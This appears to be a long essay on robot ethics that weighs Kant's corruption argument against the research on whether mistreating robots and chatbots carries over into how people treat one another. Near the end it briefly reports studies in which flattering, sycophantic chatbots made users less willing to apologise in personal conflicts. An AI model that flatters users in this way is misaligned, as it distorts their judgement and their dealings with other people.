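People winced for Spot even though it had no face, but they generally feel more for robots that resemble them. In a 2009 experiment that Darling and colleagues describe, Laurel Riek and others showed people clips of someone mistreating robots that ranged from mechanical to humanlike, then asked how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake. People favoured the humanlike robots. Quick notes that those who scored higher on a general test of empathy did not feel sorrier for the robots. He attributes this to the test, which is mostly about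 reading other people's thoughts and social signals.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, compared a six-legged "spider", a two-legged robot and a humanoid made by Unitree. Each of 201 paid online volunteers watched one 35-second video of someone abusing one of the robots, while software tracked their facial expressions through a webcam. Average self-reported anger was 3.0 for the spider, 4.2 for the two-legged robot and 4.1 for the humanoid. The two-legged robot also provoked more guilt than the spider. Yang and colleagues say the same of the humanoid, but their pairwise comparison for guilt falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

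The robots ranked differently by the volunteers' facial expressions. The software counted an average of 0.42 brief expressions of anger per viewer for the two-legged robot, against 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. Viewers had also found the two-legged robot the creepiest, which fits the "uncanny valley" hypothesis that people are uneasy about machines that look almost human. Yang and colleagues conclude that creepiness may make people more protective of a robot.

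But people abused the three robots in different ways. In the spider video, a person breaks off the robot's legs one by one, and several viewers thought this was a test of how many legs it needs. In the other videos, people laugh at the robots, kick them and push them over. Viewers might be angrier about the jeering than about the damage, whatever the robot looked like. To find the effect of appearance alone, researchers would have to film the same person treating different robots in the same way.

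Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, appear to report on the same group of 201 people, since the average age, the numbers of men and women and the average anger all match. The paper is therefore not a second confirmation, but it shows how much viewers of the same video differed. One person who watched the spider lose its legs reported thinking "Nothing, its a robot", while another thought the treatment morally acceptable but felt hurt without being able to explain why. The team also divided the volunteers by whether they gave more weight to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and purity. The two groups' ratings differed only in willingness to be physically close to the robot. In the written answers, those who favored care and fairness reacted most strongly to the two-legged and humanoid robots.

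People also grow attached to machines that look nothing like a person. A bomb-disposal robot is typically a small tracked vehicle with an arm, yet news reports describe people honouring military robots with funerals. The people who use these robots probably grow attached because each robot has a history with them and has been exposed to danger in their place, since its appearance can hardly explain the attachment. This history is real, whereas Frank's consisted of a few invented sentences. Darling and colleagues also note that people often give human names to robots they become attached to.

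People can be attached to a robot and still use it as a tool. A soldier can mourn one bomb-disposal robot and then send the next one towards a bomb.

### Sympathy without belief

Someone who flinches when a Pleo chokes might believe, at least for a moment, that it is in pain. If many people believed this, their feelings about robots would match their beliefs more closely than Coeckelbergh thinks, and Bryson's campaign to tell the public the truth about robots would be more urgent.

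*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 429 and 677 people. Participants read about a robot called George and his caretaker, Dr Richardson. In one version Richardson looks after George, and in another he regularly stabs a scalpel into George's sensors. Some participants also read that George could detect and show emotions, and others that he couldn't. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that George could feel pain.

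Harming George raised the ratings slightly. In the larger experiment, the average rose from 2.1 to 2.7 for the emotional George and from 1.3 to 1.6 for the unemotional one. Whether he could show emotions affected the ratings more than whether Richardson stabbed him. All of these averages are well below the midpoint of 4, so on the whole participants disagreed that George felt pain. Yet they considered the stabbing clearly wrong, and thought that a man who did it was less kind and helpful in general.

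The harm also had an opposite effect, which explains the word "dehumanized" in the title. Participants rated how much of a mind George had, meaning abilities such as making plans or feeling fear. The abuse raised ratings of how much pain George could feel, and participants who gave higher pain ratings also credited him with more of a mind, so the abuse indirectly raised the mind ratings. But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the abuse credited George with less of a mind. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

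Wieringa and colleagues suggest that readers automatically see a victim and then talk themselves out of it, perhaps to make the harm seem acceptable, much as some meat-eaters deny that cattle have minds. If they are right, the participants briefly did what Navon fears owners will do for years. But the researchers did not observe anyone changing their mind, and they admit that their data can't identify the cause. People who agreed that George felt pain may have differed in other ways from those who did not, and a single questionnaire cannot distinguish a first reaction from a later one.

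Other findings also suggest that people can judge the treatment of a robot without deciding what it feels. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 video clips of someone abusing either a human or a robot, and found no significant difference in how immoral they thought the abuse was. In contrast, Küster and colleagues' volunteers rated the rough treatment of Spot close to neutral on average. The results may differ because of how malicious the treatment looked in each set of clips.

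People can also describe how a robot might suffer without believing that it does, just as readers of *The Wizard of Oz* can say what would upset the Tin Woodman. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) asked 442 people in the United States how humans might treat a robot well or badly. They readily came up with ways to wrong one, such as damaging its body or corrupting its information, whether the robot was humanlike, spider-like or a plain machine. But Banks had asked them to imagine such treatment, so their answers don't show that they believed robots could suffer.

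One viewer in Yang and colleagues' study of robot abuse wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." If it is typical to feel bad for a robot while knowing that it has no feelings, telling people that robots don't suffer will correct few beliefs.

### How long the feeling lasts

These experiments support a modest version of the premise. People respond quickly to a robot's apparent pain, and they respond more when it looks human, has a story or begs. How much they feel ranges from almost nothing to a good deal. But owners live with their robots for years, while the participants spent ten minutes at most with a Pleo or a Nao. In many of the other experiments, they only watched a short video or read a page of text.

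Spending time with a robot might strengthen or wear out a person's sympathy for it. Ten minutes with a Pleo did neither, but that is too short to form a relationship. According to TechNewsWorld, long-term studies have found that some people bond with robots and others don't. Lila's owner in Massachusetts had clearly bonded with hers. Someone else might find after a month that she no longer notices her robot's whimpers, just as people stop hearing a clock. Her sympathy would have faded by itself, without her overriding it.

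An owner may have to suppress her sympathy during her first week with a robot that cries when she switches it off. The experiments don't show how many owners would still have to do so a year later.

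## The corruption argument

An owner who switches off a crying robot every night may find it easier each time. According to the corruption argument, this should worry the people around her, because a habit of ignoring apparent distress will affect how she treats them. Immanuel Kant made the argument about animals in the eighteenth century, and writers who apply it to robots usually start from his example of an old dog.

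### Kant's old dog

In his *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant describes a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him. Kant says the man fails in no duty to the dog, because a dog is incapable of judgement. But the man damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs for his duties to other people. Kant adds that someone already so cruel to animals is "no less hardened towards men". The philosopher Tobias Flattery explains in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2024) that for Kant only rationally autonomous beings have moral status. Kant granted that dogs can feel, but thought this did not affect what people owe them.

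This is a mild example of cruelty, since the man doesn't torment the dog and a well-aimed shot may cause it no pain. His fault seems to be that he gets rid of an old companion as soon as it stops being useful. Because he treats the dog as a tool, the example bears on the instrumental stance more directly than a case of torture would.

In a later work, the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant explained how the damage comes about. In a passage that Navon quotes, he says that wantonly destroying beautiful things in lifeless nature weakens a feeling that is not itself moral but helps to prepare people for morality. He considered violence towards animals worse, because it dulls a person's sympathy with their suffering and gradually uproots a disposition that is "very serviceable to morality in one's relations with other men". Kant even thought people should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its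 long service, though he counted this as a duty to themselves.

Kant argues that the cruel man wrongs himself by damaging his own character and becomes a danger to the people he deals with. He would wrong himself even if he never met anyone again. The corruption argument relies on the claim about danger to others, which is a prediction about behaviour and could be false.

Lara Denis, a philosopher whom Navon cites, thinks Kant's worry extends well beyond cruelty. On her reading, any treatment of an animal is a moral risk if it could impair a person's ability to feel love and sympathy for others, and even unloving treatment could do that. She thinks animals affect people in this way because they share an animal nature with us and engage our emotions. Robots can engage our emotions but don't share our animal nature. Navon thinks this is enough, because robots imitate behaviour that comes from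 that nature, and he claims that people respond to the imitation just as strongly. That is probably an exaggeration. People who watch someone mistreat a robot and a human report more concern for the human, and a live dog would probably also arouse more concern than a robot.

### From dogs to robots

Kate Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) makes the best-known case for applying Kant's argument to machines. It asks whether the law should give robotic companions limited protection, modelled on laws against animal abuse. Darling takes from Kant the idea that "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons", and says that it "logically extends" to robots. In an extract on the law blog barnoldlaw (2012), she adds that protecting robots may encourage "us and our children" to behave well. She also argues that, apart from any effect on character, it may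 be reason enough to change the law if people would prefer it to protect robots and the change is easy, though she allows that there could be drawbacks.

"Logically" is too strong, because only psychological evidence can show whether kicking a robot affects someone as kicking a dog does. Darling's better argument is about perception. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a short version of the paper published in IEEE Spectrum, she writes that people grow attached to a robot because they perceive it differently from a toaster, not because it is inherently different. Kant's explanation also depends on perception. The man hardens himself by getting used to ignoring what he sees in the dog, so he might harden himself the same way by ignoring what he seems to see in a robot.

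Anne Gerdes starts from the *Metaphysics of Morals* instead. As Navon reports, she reads Kant's remarks on wanton destruction as advice about building a good character, and bases people's duties regarding robots on that advice. Her approach has the advantage of applying to robots even if they are nothing like animals, because Kant's passage already covers lifeless things. But Kant thought cruelty to animals much more contrary to duty than destroying beautiful objects, so if a robot is only an object, the duty regarding it is correspondingly weak.

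Coeckelbergh argues that anyone who accepts Kant's argument about the dog must, to be consistent, also accept it about a robot. Only one of his four reasons for giving robots indirect standing concerns the character of the person who mistreats them. The other three, such as somebody else's attachment to a robot, would justify protecting robots even from people whose characters are not at risk.

Coeckelbergh imagines a "Teddy Bear 2.0" to explain why a robot deserves more care than a doll. A child with an ordinary teddy bear makes up its feelings and knows she is playing. A robotic bear moves and answers, which helps create the illusion that it has feelings, so Coeckelbergh expects people to have stronger reasons of all four kinds not to mistreat it. He also recognises that technology's effects on behaviour are hard to measure, and suggests that the argument could be about a person's virtue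 without any claim about later harm. That version may still be a good argument, but it gives no reason to think that someone who mistreats a robot is a danger to other people.

Coeckelbergh once doubted the whole approach. Flattery quotes him as suspecting, in 2010, that moral consideration should depend at least partly on whoever receives it, not only on concern for ourselves. This is a serious objection to Kant's view of dogs, since most people think that a man who torments his dog wrongs the dog. The objection has much less force for robots because, as Flattery answers, if robots cannot feel, Kant's argument leaves no one out. The argument may therefore suit robots better than the animals Kant had in mind.

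### The steps of the argument

Flattery states the argument about robots in three steps. When robots look and act as if they could feel, people who regularly treat them badly become more likely to treat humans badly. People ought to avoid whatever makes this more likely. So they ought to avoid treating such robots badly. By "badly" he means in ways that would be wrong if the robot had moral status. That covers kicking a robot, but it could also cover selling it or shutting it in a cupboard for a month, which most owners would regard as ordinary use.

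This version is about how people act. The instrumental stance is about what people owe robots and how they should regard them, so an argument against it needs further steps:

1. Social robots evoke empathy in people.
2. The instrumental stance requires people to override that empathy.
3. Repeatedly overriding empathy weakens the disposition to feel it.
4. People's good treatment of one another depends on that disposition.
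5. So the instrumental stance endangers other people.

Experiments with videos, mallets and off switches support a modest version of the first premise. We need research on carry-over to learn whether overriding empathy weakens it. Before looking at that evidence, though, we should check that the key words mean the same thing throughout the argument.

The corruption argument may use "empathy" in different senses in different premises. The experiments mostly measured distress at a robot's apparent pain, whereas treating others well seems to depend more on concern for their welfare. If robot owners stop flinching at pain but remain concerned for others, as surgeons do, the argument fails even though each premise is true in some sense of the word.

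"That disposition" is also ambiguous. If an owner loses only her disposition to feel for robots, nobody is worse off, including the robots. The argument works only if the same disposition responds to apparent distress in both robots and people. Flattery explicitly assumes this, writing that our moral responses are "wired generally to respond to behaviors that appear to indicate sentience". He finds it plausible that mistreating robots could weaken those responses, but grants that there is little rigorous evidence of this.

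### Striking a robot and switching it off

Suppose a man has a humanoid robot that clears the table and reminds him to take his pills. One evening it drops a dish, so he shouts at it and hits it. It cries out and raises its arms. When he goes to switch it off at bedtime, it begs him not to, as Nao did in the switching-off experiment. He switches it off anyway because he wants to sleep. Suppose he does both regularly.

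When a father hits a social robot, its cry may give him a pang, which he overrides if he hits it again. He is also practising responding to annoyance by shouting at and hitting something that reacts much as a frightened person would, and he could easily do the same to his son. This habit might spread even if his sympathy remained intact, since people can hit someone and feel sorry for them straight afterwards. This makes carry-over more plausible than if he had merely ignored the robot's apparent feelings.

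But regarding the robot as a tool doesn't require him to hit it. People regard their dishwashers as tools and seldom hit them. Bryson would tell him that he is damaging a useful machine and falling short of common decency. If the corruption argument succeeds here, it shows that he should stop hitting the robot, which he can do while still thinking of it as a tool.

The off switch is a better test of the stance, because someone who regards a robot as a tool will switch it off when he has finished with it. If the robot's plea to stay on bothers him, he has to override the feeling. But he is only practising calm refusal, and he has good reason to refuse because he believes nobody will be worse off. Nobody thinks parents become callous by refusing a child who begs to stay up, even though they know the child minds.

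A critic could object that parents act for the child's sake and stay attentive to her, whereas the man only wants quiet. He may be more like a commuter who passes the same beggar every morning and stops noticing him after a month. That comparison is more worrying, but the two habits may not have the same effect, because the commuter learns to ignore a real need while the man ignores a feeling he correctly judges to be misplaced.

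Critics could also point out how often owners switch their robots off. Few owners will ever hit a robot, but nearly all will use the off switch, perhaps every day for years. If each use had even a tiny effect, the total could exceed the harm done by a few violent owners. This is possible, but the conclusion depends on the size of an effect nobody has measured.

Critics have a stronger argument if they say that the stance gives people an excuse to override their empathy, rather than that it requires them to. Thinking that the robot is only a machine may let the man dismiss the pang that would otherwise have stopped him, even though the thought doesn't cause him to lose his temper. The ordinary view of tools, as Gunkel describes it, would give people this excuse, but Bryson's view would not. The danger comes from thinking that people may do what they like with a tool, so anyone who tells the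 public that robots are tools should add that decency still applies.

The man's daughter may also be watching. The philosopher Paula Sweeney quotes David Levy as arguing that people who mistreat humanlike robots set an example of how to treat human beings. Levy was writing about artificially conscious robots, but a child can learn from the example whether or not the robot feels anything. She can learn just by seeing what her father does when he is annoyed, without suppressing any empathy herself. If she asks why he switched the robot off when it was begging, he can explain that it is a machine and does not mind. If he says the same after hitting it, he has still shown her that adults hit things when they are angry.

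Years later the robot wears out and the man takes it to be recycled. This comes closest to Kant's example, and on Denis's reading there may be something unloving about it. But Kant's man ended the dog's life to save the expense of keeping it, whereas a robot has no life to lose. Flattery also notes that Kant's duty is "imperfect", which leaves people some latitude in how and when they fulfil it. An owner could presumably maintain her sympathy by looking after her neighbours and still throw the robot away.

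### Telling robots from people

Johnson and Verdicchio object to comparing robots with animals because only animals suffer, an objection that would also count against applying Kant's argument about animals to robots. They do accept some similarities, which the University of Bergen lists as their otherness, the attachment they inspire, their capacity for training, and their potential to help or harm people. In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), Danaher complains that Johnson and Verdicchio mostly assert, rather than argue, that future robots will not suffer either. He is right, but the corruption argument already assumes that the robot feels nothing.

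*Flattery* has a better answer to the objection that robots don't really suffer. Kant thought that dogs had no claims, so his argument didn't rest on a dog's claim to be spared suffering. His concern was that a person who perceives the suffering gets used to ignoring it. If a robot's behaviour gives people a similar impression, they may get used to ignoring that too, even though the robot isn't suffering.

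Sweeney therefore bases the objection on what people believe. According to Flattery, she says we believe that pain causes an animal's cries but explicitly believe that it doesn't cause a robot's. On this view, the man who hits his robot is forming a habit of hitting things he believes cannot feel, so the habit doesn't extend to his son, who he believes can.

Flattery replies that our moral reactions depend mainly on how something behaves, and much less on what we believe about it. He mentions workshops in which Darling gave groups of people Pleo toy dinosaurs to play with for about forty-five minutes, then told them to destroy the toys. Everyone refused, though they did not think the Pleos could feel. People were also upset in 2015 when someone dismembered hitchBOT, a simple robot that its makers had sent hitchhiking.

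These cases show that people can go on feeling for a robot after they know the feeling is misplaced. That knowledge may still affect what they learn when they override the feeling. A nervous flyer who learns to ignore her fear during turbulence doesn't become reckless when she crosses the road, because she has learned only that the fear is misplaced on aeroplanes. A robot's owner might likewise learn that pity is misplaced with robots, and feel as much for people as she always did. Flattery's examples can't rule this out, because they concern reactions to robots and not later conduct towards people.

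Johnson and Verdicchio add that farmers and abattoir workers do violence of a sort to animals, yet many of them are never violent toward people. If these workers can distinguish people from animals that really suffer, robot owners should find it easier to distinguish people from machines. But the example doesn't show that the work has no effect, just as the many smokers who never get lung cancer don't show that smoking is safe. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who do this work with similar people who don't.

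Critics could also reply that people need time to tell when empathy is due, but often do the right thing before they have had time to think. Flattery says that we rely on quick responses because we cannot deliberate about every encounter that might matter morally. When a stranger stumbles on the stairs, a bystander puts out a hand without first asking what sort of being is falling. If years of ignoring robots had slowed that response, the bystander would react too late, even if he knew that the stranger was human.

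Telling robots from people will also get harder as robots improve. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, holds that Kant's argument becomes stronger the more a machine resembles a human being. Someone used to cutting off a pleading machine might do the same to a telephone caller who turns out to be a person. The objection is therefore strongest for adults dealing with obvious robots, and weaker for young children, who may still be learning to tell robots from people.

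Writing about sexual violence, Robert Sparrow argues that what a man does to a female robot can encourage him to do the same to women only if the act represents doing it to a woman. By the same reasoning, a man who hits his robot as he would thump a jammed printer is less likely to be encouraged to hit people than one who pictures his wife. Flattery objects that people have moral reactions to robots even when they don't seem to be thinking of anyone else, and that if they are unconsciously thinking of someone, the robot's likeness to a human could be enough to trigger the thought. But Sparrow's claim is about what encourages people to act. Even if someone winces at a robot without picturing a person, it doesn't follow that hitting it will change how he treats people.

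### Whether good treatment depends on empathy

Even if robots did dull people's empathy, this would harm others only if people needed empathy to behave well. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), doubts that they do. By empathy he means feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out particular people, often those close to us or like us, and leaves everyone else in the dark. He discusses an experiment in which Daniel Batson and others told people about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. People who were asked to imagine how she felt were more willing to move her ahead of children who might have needed the treatment more. Bloom would rather people relied on compassion, by which he means caring about others without sharing their feelings, and on reasoning about how to help.

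The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes a different case in *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011), arguing that people often judge an act to be wrong without empathising with a victim. People condemn tax evasion, for example, though it has no obvious victim. Most people also think it wrong to kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients, even though they could empathise with the five. Prinz thinks emotions such as anger and guilt do more than empathy to make people act on their moral judgements. If he and Bloom are right, an owner who no longer empathises with her robot may still have everything she needs to treat people well.

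Kant could accept much of this. He called shared feeling serviceable to morality but did not claim that morality was impossible without it. The corruption argument likewise requires only that empathy often helps. Empathy may do little to stop people cheating on their taxes, but it probably helps a father notice that his son is frightened and stop shouting. Critics of the tool view worry mainly about this kind of face-to-face conduct.

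Bloom's preference for compassion doesn't remove the danger either. The man who hits his robot may be overriding an impulse to look after it as well as a shared feeling of pain. If overriding an impulse weakens it, he could be weakening the compassion that Bloom recommends. Empathy may also matter more to children than to adults, because a child who feels another's distress has an immediate reason not to hit him again. Prinz thinks parents can teach children not to hit without relying on empathy. He may be right, but parents who can also use empathy have an advantage.

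The premise that good treatment depends on empathy is therefore plausible if "depends on" means "gets some help from", but this reading weakens the conclusion. An owner whose empathy had faded would have lost one support for decent behaviour, but she would still have her sense of guilt, her principles and the disapproval of her friends.

### How much risk is enough

In a passage that Flattery quotes, Anderson says that ethical laws must require respect for things without moral standing "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. This standard is too strict. Flattery raises the worry that the same reasoning would require the law to ban a third drink and stressful jobs such as policing. He answers that lawmakers could protect only the robots that most resemble humans or animals, but admits that it is hard to decide how much of morality the law should enforce.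 He also points out that existing property law would not be enough, because it only stops people from smashing robots that belong to someone else.

Anyone who accepts the argument can also propose changing the robot. Johnson and Verdicchio say that if cruelty to humanoid robots did make people crueller to each other, lawmakers could restrict either what people do to robots or how companies design them. A manufacturer can build a robot that doesn't plead, whereas nobody can redesign a dog so that it doesn't suffer. Flattery thinks supporters of the argument should prefer redesign where possible, since giving robots rights would protect the machines that create the risk.

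Whether the man at home should change how he treats his robot depends on what he would have to give up. He loses nothing worth having if he stops hitting it, so even a small chance that the habit would spread to his son is reason enough to stop. But he would lose sleep if he stopped switching it off, so he could reasonably ask for some evidence first.

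## Evidence on carry-over from robots to people

There is very little evidence on whether the way people treat robots carries over to how they treat other people. To show carry-over, researchers would have to change how people treat a robot and then check whether those people treat others differently. Nobody appears to have published a long-term study of this kind. The existing evidence consists of short experiments with chatbots and game-playing programs, a few observations of children with voice assistants, and older research on violent video games, cruelty to animals and the suppression of compassion.

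Many people expect carry-over anyway, though the examples here are opinions about what would happen. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on robots in health care, education and the home. One concern it lists is the robot as "corruptor", meaning that people learn bad ways of interacting by mistreating it. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, and one thought that anyone who did it often enough would make a habit of it.

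Rough treatment of a robot could also make people gentler with each other. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, call this possibility "relief" and the opposite one "practice". The designer Michal Luria has proposed robots for relief, and made a cushion that shakes harder the more sharp tools someone sticks into it. Guingrich and Graziano doubt that this approach would work, because research on catharsis suggests that people who act out their anger do not become less aggressive and sometimes become more so. But that research doesn't show that a habit of shouting at a machine carries over to how someone treats people.

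### Blaming and praising ChatGPT

The experiment that comes closest to the question used a chatbot. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American workplace supervisors to have ChatGPT draft and then improve a public statement about a toy that had made children ill. Some were told to praise the program, others to tell it to be ashamed of itself, others to express anger, and the rest to stay neutral. They all then wrote a short email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product.

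Two raters scored 151 emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each writer belonged to. Hostility averaged 2.08 among writers who had blamed ChatGPT and 1.21 among those who had praised it. The writers who had blamed it also expressed more disappointment in their emails.

Bernays and colleagues conclude that people become more hostile after blaming the program, but they report differences only between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone. Praising ChatGPT may have made people kinder while blaming it had no effect. The email also came soon after the scolding and similarly called for a response to somebody's poor work, so the participants may have stayed in the same frame of mind. There is also no sign that they overrode sympathy for ChatGPT. They were following instructions, and people have little reason to feel sorry for a program that writes press statements.

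### Believing that a partner is a machine

Other experimenters have kept the partner's behaviour the same and changed only what people believe about it. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Tey and others with 1,261 people in total. Everyone talked to the same GPT-4 model, but some thought it was an AI and others a person called Alex. Those who knew they were talking to an AI made more demands, and then judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59 per cent of the other group.

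The largest experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play ten rounds with a computer program. They told half the players it was a bot and the other half it was a person. Each player then played ten rounds with a real stranger.

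People who thought they had been playing a bot cooperated less with the stranger. In the first of two experiments, they were also more likely to suspect that the stranger was another bot, which could explain the result. Harrell and Traeger paired the players differently in the second experiment. The groups no longer differed overall in this suspicion, and the effect shrank but remained. The odds of cooperating were about a quarter lower after playing a supposed bot, so if half of the players would otherwise have cooperated in a given round, roughly 43 per cent would cooperate.

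Harrell and Traeger also asked players in the second experiment how much empathy they felt for their first partner. Players felt less for a bot, and those who felt less cooperated less with the stranger. Adjusting for empathy reduced the effect of the bot but didn't remove it. Lower empathy for a machine thus went with worse treatment of a person, as the corruption argument would predict. But players answered these questions before the first round and felt less as soon as they heard that their partner was a bot, so they had not yet had any empathy to override. The experimenters also didn't control how much empathy each player felt, and people who readily feel for a "Robot M" may be more cooperative in general.

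These experiments still give critics of the tool view some support, because they suggest that people don't keep their dealings with machines entirely separate from their dealings with each other. The defence that people can tell robots from humans assumes that they do. But the experiments compared a machine with a supposed human being, whereas a robot's owner knows that it is a robot whether she regards it as a tool or as a companion. To test the effect of regarding robots as tools, experimenters would have to tell everyone that the partner was a machine and vary how they encouraged people to regard it.

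The bot's own behaviour mattered too. People who had played a bot that copied their move from the previous round cooperated more in their game with the stranger, though in the second experiment this benefit had faded by about halfway through. People who had played a bot that never cooperated became less cooperative as the game went on. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a similar influence in experiments where people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to apologise in a personal conflict. These effects come from how machines treat people, so they would occur even if everyone treated machines politely.

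An experiment by Kim and McGill poses a problem for the critics. According to Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people who watched a video of a robot dancing were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched a robot move objects. Gu and colleagues explain that when machines seem to have social and emotional abilities, people come to see humans as more like machines, and so as less human. The experiment somewhat supports Bryson's claim that calling machines persons devalues people. If the result holds up, seeing a robot as more than a tool also carries a risk.

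### Three weeks with a companion

All of these effects appeared within a single session. In a 21-day trial published in 2025, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, the quality of their social lives, or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

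This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use. But Guingrich and Graziano let people talk to Replika as they pleased, so we can't learn from the trial whether rude users fared worse than polite ones, and they did not measure empathy. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a slight effect. With 78 people finishing in one group and 77 in the other, it would usually detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations but miss one of 0.2 about three times in four.

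Participants who attributed more of a mind to Replika reported better effects on their relationships with family and friends. Kim and McGill's result would lead us to expect the opposite. But people who enjoyed the chatbot may have rated both its mind and its benefits generously. Such ratings also call for caution because people in the control group attributed some mental states to the word games.

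Gu and colleagues mention a four-week study in which heavier users of a chatbot reported spending less time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the heavier users may have been lonelier to begin with. Gu and colleagues suspect that people who get used to giving a chatbot curt orders will gradually become curt with each other. They call this "norm leakage" and acknowledge that most of the evidence is short-term. They point out that messaging apps already encourage people to be brief and direct, so a general decline in politeness would not show that chatbots had caused it.

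### Children and voice assistants

Children might be more susceptible than adults, and parents worry about what their children learn from Alexa. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether 22 children aged five to ten would carry a habit learned from an agent into conversations with people. An animated character on a tablet, secretly controlled by a researcher, told each child that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. The child then talked to a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher, each of whom also slowed down at some point.

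Seventeen of the children said "bungo" to the second character and fifteen said it to their parent, but only four said it to the researcher. According to the University of Washington (2021), where Hiniker works, the children often waited patiently for the researcher to finish. With their parents they used the word playfully, and some families turned it into an inside joke at home.

So children do carry a habit of speech from a machine to people, but selectively. Both sides of the debate can cite this, because the children adapted to whomever they were talking to, as defenders of the tool view would predict, but they also used the word at home, the setting of the earlier example of the man and his son. The word was harmless nonsense, and they had known it for less than an hour. Hiniker told GeekWire that voice assistants might still influence children in subtle ways.

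A less comforting study, described in Guingrich and Graziano's 2024 review, followed 18 families' use of a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers reported that children gave the assistant loud commands in an aggressive tone, and often used that tone with friends and family too. One parent said their son shouted when ignored because he thought that what worked on Google would work on a parent.

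Of all this research, the family study comes closest to long-term evidence about how people treat a talking machine. But it had no comparison group, and small children also shout at their parents in homes without a speaker. The parent's explanation is that the boy has learned that shouting gets results, which he could learn without ever feeling empathy for the speaker. If so, a parent may be able to correct the habit by no longer rewarding the shouting, however the boy treats the speaker.

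### Cruel people and cruel acts

Abuse of machines is common. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites studies in which verbal abuse made up from 10 to more than 40 per cent of what people said to artificial agents. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), automatic screening flagged extremely harmful content in about 27 per cent of dialogues with companion chatbots, and users usually started it. The 27 per cent includes sexual and violent language as well as harassment, so it overstates how often people were cruel to the chatbot.

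We wouldn't know how to recognize cruelty caused by abusing robots, even though we might expect to see it by now if such abuse readily made people cruel. According to the title of the 2018 paper, people who verbally abuse robots also tend to be more antisocial in general. A survey could therefore find that they treat their colleagues badly without showing that the robots had anything to do with it, since someone with a short temper will shout at both.

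Researchers who study cruelty to animals also struggle to tell whether it makes people violent or only shares a cause with violence. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared 153 people prosecuted for animal cruelty in Massachusetts with neighbours of the same sex and similar age. About 37 per cent of the animal abusers had a record of violent crime, compared with 7 per cent of the neighbours. The violence was no more likely to follow the cruelty than to precede it, whereas Kant's claim that cruelty to animals hardens people implies that the cruelty should come first. The abusers also had more convictions for theft and drug offences, which have little to do with hardened sympathy. A shared cause, such as a general disregard for rules or a violent home, explains this pattern better.

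Even if cruelty to animals does make people more violent, mistreating robots would probably have a weaker effect. Someone who beats a dog knows that it suffers and either lacks concern for its suffering or has overcome that concern, while someone who mistreats a robot has only ignored the appearance of suffering.

### Violent video games

Video games are a better comparison in this respect, because players also know that their victims feel nothing. Researchers have studied these games for decades, with far more participants than any study of robots has had.

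In a 2018 meta-analysis, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played violent video games more were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after accounting for their initial aggression. The standardised effect was about 0.11, and fell to about 0.08 after accounting for all the other factors the studies had measured. Both figures are close to a correlation of 0.1.

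Suppose the correlation between how roughly owners treat their robots and how callously they treat people were 0.1. Differences in how owners treat robots would then account for 1 per cent (0.1 squared) of the variance in callousness. If both traits follow a bell curve and we divide owners into a rougher half and a gentler half, about 53 per cent of the rougher owners would be more callous than the typical owner, compared with 47 per cent of the gentler ones. Nobody could tell from this whether a particular owner was dangerous. But among a million owners, the rougher half would contain about 30,000 more people who are more callous than the typical owner than the gentler half would. If rough treatment of robots caused this difference, it would matter to the people around those owners.

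Critics of the research on violent games doubt that the games cause aggression. In 2020 Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson combined 28 long-term studies and found a correlation of about 0.06, with weaker results in the better studies. They argue that flaws in the questionnaires could easily produce an association this small. Prescott and her colleagues could reply that a small effect is still an effect. But the studies did not assign anyone to play, so an unmeasured factor, such as lax parenting, could explain a good part of the association even if it is real. Sparrow bases his objection to mistreating robots on character, partly to avoid this dispute.

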